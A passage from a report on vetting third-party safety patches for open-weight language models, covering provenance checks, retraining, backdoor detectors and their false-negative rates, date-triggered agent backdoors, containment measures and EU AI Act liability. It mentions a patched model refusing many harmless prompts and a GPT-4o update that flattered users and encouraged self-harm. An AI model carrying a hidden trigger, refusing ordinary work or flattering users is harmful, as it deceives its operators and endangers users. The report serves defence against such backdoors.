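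Suppliers often use other models to write their training examples, so the recipe should cover that step too. If the supplier publishes the teacher model, its instructions and its settings, the company can use deterministic inference to generate the data again and compare. It could also read the instructions and find, for example, one telling the teacher to love wolves. If the trait is in the teacher's weights instead, the data will still match, and the company has to test the teacher itself, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. The company usually can't regenerate the data exactly if the teacher is a closed model that runs only on its developer's servers.

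### Making one's own patch instead

A company that has repeated the recipe can use its own copy of the patch instead of the supplier's, so it hardly matters whether the two are identical. An exact match mainly helps people who don't repeat the training, because one rebuilder they trust can publish a hash for them to check the supplier's file against.

The company can go further by replacing the data while keeping the supplier's code and settings. By the estimate above, the computing would still cost only a few dollars, so most of the effort would go into preparing the examples. For the coding assistant, the company could collect malware requests and have the unpatched base model write the refusals, following the company's own instruction. The teacher and the student would then be the same model. That is the riskiest combination if the teacher has a hidden trait, but it is much less of a concern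 here because any trait in the base model's weights is already in the student.

A company that does this no longer has to trust the supplier's data, but it still has to trust the base model. The patch may also still be flawed. RealSafe-R1's developers were skilled and well-intentioned, but their models still refused many harmless prompts. A less experienced company could easily do worse, and would need to run the same tests on its own patch as on a stranger's.

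For a narrow change such as refusing malware requests, making the patch in-house looks better. For a patch meant to work across dozens of topics and languages, most companies would do better to use a supplier's published data and spend their time inspecting it, because few could write good examples in Hausa and Amharic.

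## What evidence to demand before adopting a patch

A company that wants to use a supplier's patch instead of making its own has four claims to check. The table shows what to ask the supplier for, what the company can check alone, and what it still won't know.

| Claim | Evidence from the supplier | Check the adopter can make alone | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | A signature covering every file, and a signing identity published somewhere other than the download page | Verify the signature against that identity and pin the hash | That the supplier is honest and competent, and still controls its key |
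| Which base it comes from | The exact base version and its hash, and an adapter instead of a full checkpoint where possible | Get the base from its developer and attach the adapter to that copy, or run a lineage test on a full checkpoint | That the base has no backdoor, and that a full checkpoint has no unknown fine-tune in its history |
| It makes the stated change | Test prompts, scoring method and failure rates, broken down by topic and language | Run new prompts on the final set-up, enough of them to support the claimed rate | Behaviour in languages, phrasings and long conversations that nobody tested |
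| It makes no other change | Training data, code, settings and random seed, plus a list of known side effects | Repeat the training, read the data, compare weights and probabilities with the base, and run a trigger scanner | That no trigger has escaped all of these checks |

The last row requires the most from suppliers, and many will refuse, some for honest reasons such as a licence that forbids sharing the data. Whatever the reason, a company without the data has only tests and detectors to support the fourth claim, and it should limit its use of the patch accordingly.

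### What a clean scan is worth

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for Lazarus edits flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 contains a backdoor and that the detector performs equally well on all of them. Among a million patches, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 914 | 86 | 1,000 |
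| Clean | 96,903 | 902,097 | 999,000 |

P(backdoor | flagged) = 914 / (914 + 96,903) ≈ 0.9%

P(backdoor | not flagged) = 86 / (86 + 902,097) ≈ 1 in 10,500

A flagged patch is about nine times as likely to contain a backdoor as a patch chosen at random, but 99 out of 100 flagged patches are still clean. A company that rejected every flagged patch would lose about 106 good ones for each backdoored one it avoided, so it makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to examine the patch more closely.

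The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how common backdoored patches are. The lack of known cases suggests a lower number, but how easy an attack is gives a reason not to go too low. Youssef and colleagues describe an editing method that plants a backdoor in two minutes with 15 poisoned samples.

The 1 in 10,500 estimate is doubtful, partly because the test included only 35 edited models. The detector could be missing as many as 23% of such edits, which would change the estimate to about 1 in 3,900. A bigger problem is that every edited model in the test came from the same attack. Suppose only one backdoor in ten resembles a Lazarus edit, and the detector flags the other nine no more often than it flags clean models. An unflagged patch would then have a 1 in 1,100 chance of containing a backdoor, so the company would have learned almost nothing from the scan.

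Running more detectors helps less if they all miss the same kinds of backdoor. If three detectors had these same rates and made their mistakes independently, a patch that passed all three would have about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of containing a backdoor. If one in five backdoors were of a kind that none of the three could detect, the chance would instead be about 1 in 5,000, and adding more detectors with the same blind spot would barely lower it. The three detectors together would also flag more than a quarter of all clean patches.

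The methods described earlier often miss the same problems. Every method that subtracts the base model misses a backdoor in the base, and most detectors may also miss a hidden exception in a model's refusals. A company with time for three checks should choose ones that fail for different reasons, such as reading the training data, comparing the weights and testing the finished model.

### Three levels of demand

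How much evidence is enough depends on what a backdoor could do. Let p be the probability of a backdoor after all the checks, D the damage it would probably cause, and B the benefit of the patch over the best alternative. Adopting the patch is worthwhile, roughly, if

B > p × D

Suppose the probability of a backdoor, p, is 1 in 1,100. If a backdoor would cost $1,000, the expected loss is about 90 cents, and almost any useful patch is worth having. If it would cost $5 million, the expected loss is about $4,500, and paying for better evidence starts to make sense. If a single incident could bankrupt a company, the company should be more cautious than the expected loss alone would justify.

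For a private chatbot that one person runs on a laptop without tools, the main danger is ordinary malware in the download. The user should insist on a file format that can't run code, refuse any repository that requires running its own code, and use a chat template that someone has reviewed. A few dozen test prompts will show whether the patch does roughly what its description says, and inspecting the weights would be excessive.

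Strangers write the prompts in a customer-facing service, so an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can type it. The company running the service should demand the exact version of the base model, failure rates for each language it serves, and a signature from a supplier that gives its real name. It should then run its own tests, with at least 300 prompts for each language or topic where it wants to claim a failure rate below 1%. It should also compare the patched weights with the base model's, and repeat the tests on the hardware and at the numerical precision it will use.

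If the model can run commands and reach passwords or production systems, the company should demand the whole training recipe, repeat the training and review the data. If the supplier won't provide the recipe, the company should not use the patch in an agent with this access, however good the test results are. The same standard applies to a customer service bot that can issue refunds or look up accounts.

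### The alternatives, and the cost of refusing

Refusing a patch can also do harm. Suppose the coding assistant gets 20 requests for malware a month, some from curious employees and some from an intruder with a stolen login. Without the patch, it answers nearly all of them. A company that refuses a good patch because of a 1 in 1,100 chance of a backdoor accepts a known harm to avoid an unlikely one. The base model may also have a backdoor of its own, which refusing the patch would not remove.

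An external filter, such as a guard model, is often the best alternative for a narrow problem like this one because it leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has an open-weight model can switch such a filter off. This is a serious weakness for a developer that releases weights publicly, but it matters much less to a company whose employees can reach the model only through its server.

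A guard model can have a backdoor too, as the experiments on image guards showed. But if the company's software accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" from the guard, a backdoor can do little more than let through a request that the unpatched assistant would have answered anyway, or block a harmless one. It can't insert a redirected web request into someone's program. The drawbacks are that a second model has to run on every request and some questions are wrongly blocked.

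An update from the base model's developer is preferable to an equally good third-party patch because it adds no new party to trust. It still needs a signature check and testing. The main drawback is that the developer may never release one, because they may not care whether a coding assistant refuses to write malware.

Making the patch in-house removes the need to trust a supplier's data, but the company then has to write good examples itself. Using no patch is reasonable if the harm is small, for example because only five trusted people use the assistant.

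### A decision on the coding assistant

Suppose that the supplier of the coding assistant's patch is a small firm with a registered name, and that it provides an adapter, a signature, 15,000 training examples, and its code and settings. The firm describes the patch as follows: it refuses requests for malware in English and French, and may wrongly refuse some innocent security questions. The company's evidence file, with invented results, might look like this:

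1. Who made it. The signature matches the identity in the firm's contract, and the company has pinned the hash.
2. Which base it comes from. The company attached the adapter to its own copy of the base, whose hash matches the official release.
3. That it makes the stated change. On the company's own hardware, the model refused all 300 malware requests in English and 291 of 300 in French. It also refused 12 of 200 innocent security questions, up from 4 before the patch. Its programming scores did not change noticeably.
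4. That it makes no other change. Repeating the training on the same kind of chip produced an identical file. Another model searched the examples for malware requests that did not end in a refusal and listed 23. An employee read them and found that all 23 were harmless questions. The base model had written the refusals, so no other teacher could have passed on a hidden trait. A comparison of probabilities with the base, and a trigger search that counted refusals, turned up nothing unusual.

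The French result supports a claim of roughly 97%, which is worse than the English one but far better than no patch. The company could accept the extra refusals of innocent questions. The fourth item is the strongest evidence, because the identical file rules out any edit after training. The main remaining risks are a backdoor in the base model, which the company already accepts, and a poisoned example that both the searching model and the employee missed. The company could reduce the second risk by reading all the examples, which would take about 125 hours.

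On this evidence, the company should adopt the patch where the model only suggests code that developers review before they run it. Before connecting the patched model to an agent with credentials, the company should read the remaining examples and run a trial with restricted permissions.

The decision would be different if the firm had withheld its training data, which few suppliers publish. The first three items and every test result would look the same, but the company would have only a few detectors to support the fourth claim. A filter in front of the unpatched assistant would give the company most of the patch's benefit with much less risk.

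### Limiting the damage if the evidence is wrong

Even an adopter who knows nothing about a backdoor controls most of the conditions it needs to steal data. Zeng and colleagues advise giving an agent access to credentials, sensitive files and production systems only when it needs them.

Restricting network access is especially useful. If the agent can connect only to approved hosts, a payload that tries to download a script from any other host fails, and the attempt appears in the log. The company can then discover the backdoor without guessing the trigger. The restriction is weaker if the approved hosts include a site where anyone can upload files, such as a public code host, because an attacker could put the script there.

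Zeng and colleagues recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls. The logs should be on a machine the agent can't write to, since a malicious script running with the agent's privileges could otherwise delete them. The company should also record the full input and the hash of the model that received it, so that someone can replay the session and look for the trigger.

They also recommend human approval before an agent runs commands, changes files or sends data out. Nobody can carefully review 10,000 actions a day, so a company with a busy agent would have to require approval only for the riskiest ones, such as using a credential or contacting a new host. Even then, a reviewer may approve a malicious command that looks like a routine software installation.

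A staged rollout gives the patched model a small share of the work first, preferably where a failure would do little harm. If a trigger comes up by chance in one session out of 5,000, a trial of 2,000 sessions has a 33% chance of encountering it, and a trial of 20,000 has a 98% chance. A trial won't reveal a trigger that only the attacker will type. It can also end too early. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that attacks when it sees "2027-01-01" in the terminal. Such an agent could easily pass a trial in December 2026. Setting the test machine's clock forward is an easy way to look for date triggers.

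Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do that because the model ran on its own servers. A supplier can't withdraw a patch from an adopter's machines, so the adopter has to keep the previous version ready in case it needs to roll back, and arrange to hear about problems. A patch supplied as an adapter is easy to roll back because the adopter only has to detach it.

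Switching models doesn't undo what the payload has already done. The company also has to replace every credential the agent could reach, clear the agent's stored memory and review the code it wrote. In the meantime, the unpatched assistant will write malware again, so it helps to have a filter ready.

### What researchers and governments recommend

The most relevant government guidance is from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated in March 2026. It recommends trusted sources, file formats that can't run code, hashes and signatures, and an AI bill of materials. It also advises organisations to keep a registry of approved model versions and to test each new version before approving it. After deployment, they should monitor inputs and outputs and have a plan for incidents.

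Zeng and colleagues agree with the Australian guidance on tracing a model's origin and monitoring it, but they put much more emphasis on inspecting the weights. They want hubs and vendors to have AI agents audit every model and compare it with its declared base. The Australian guidance mentions scanners for malware hidden in a model, but not this comparison. Zeng and colleagues also want vendors to test agent platforms against backdoored models as well as prompt injection. The guidance mentions minimal permissions, but only for AI software in general.

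The government guidance is stronger on dealing with suppliers. It recommends contracts with security requirements and audit rights, and asks organisations to make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities. Zeng and colleagues advise asking vendors for the declared base, the modifications and the audit evidence, but don't discuss contracts.

Testing usually won't reveal a malicious change to a model if the change has a secret trigger. The government guidance could give readers the opposite impression, because it describes malicious changes as "hard to detect before testing". The guidance also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to disrupt anything hidden in it. This can work, but it can also activate an attack, so it has to be done before the final tests.

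Neither set of recommendations includes a threshold for accepting or rejecting a model. In both, each check is one layer among several. Microsoft takes the same view and warns against treating its trigger scanner as a "silver bullet".

### Who is legally answerable in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or as a safety component in certain products.

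For models, most duties fall on the provider, normally the party that develops a model and releases it under its own name. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

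The coding assistant's adapter took about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. Even the lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 23,000 times that, so the supplier would almost certainly not count as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a supplier that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

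Computation is a poor measure of danger here, because a Lazarus edit needs almost none. The base developer keeps its duties for the original release, but nobody seems to have a duty under these rules to document a small patch. Contract law and criminal law may still apply to a supplier that plants a backdoor, if anyone can identify it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

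For high-risk systems, responsibility can move to the adopter. Under the current text of the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*), a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then has to supply documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

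An in-house coding assistant would not normally be high-risk. If a company put a patched model into a high-risk system, the supplier of the model or component would have to agree in writing on what information and access it will provide. Free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt from this duty. The same patch might therefore fall under the duty if released as a full checkpoint, which looks like a model, but be exempt if released as an adapter, which looks more like a component.

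These high-risk rules do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It is also unclear when a patch counts as a substantial modification. The AI Office was still working on guidelines about this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

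For now, a company that wants to hold a supplier responsible for a patch needs a contract, which it can't get from an anonymous account. The contract should name the exact base model, require the supplier to report any problem promptly, and give the company the data and access it needs to run its own checks.
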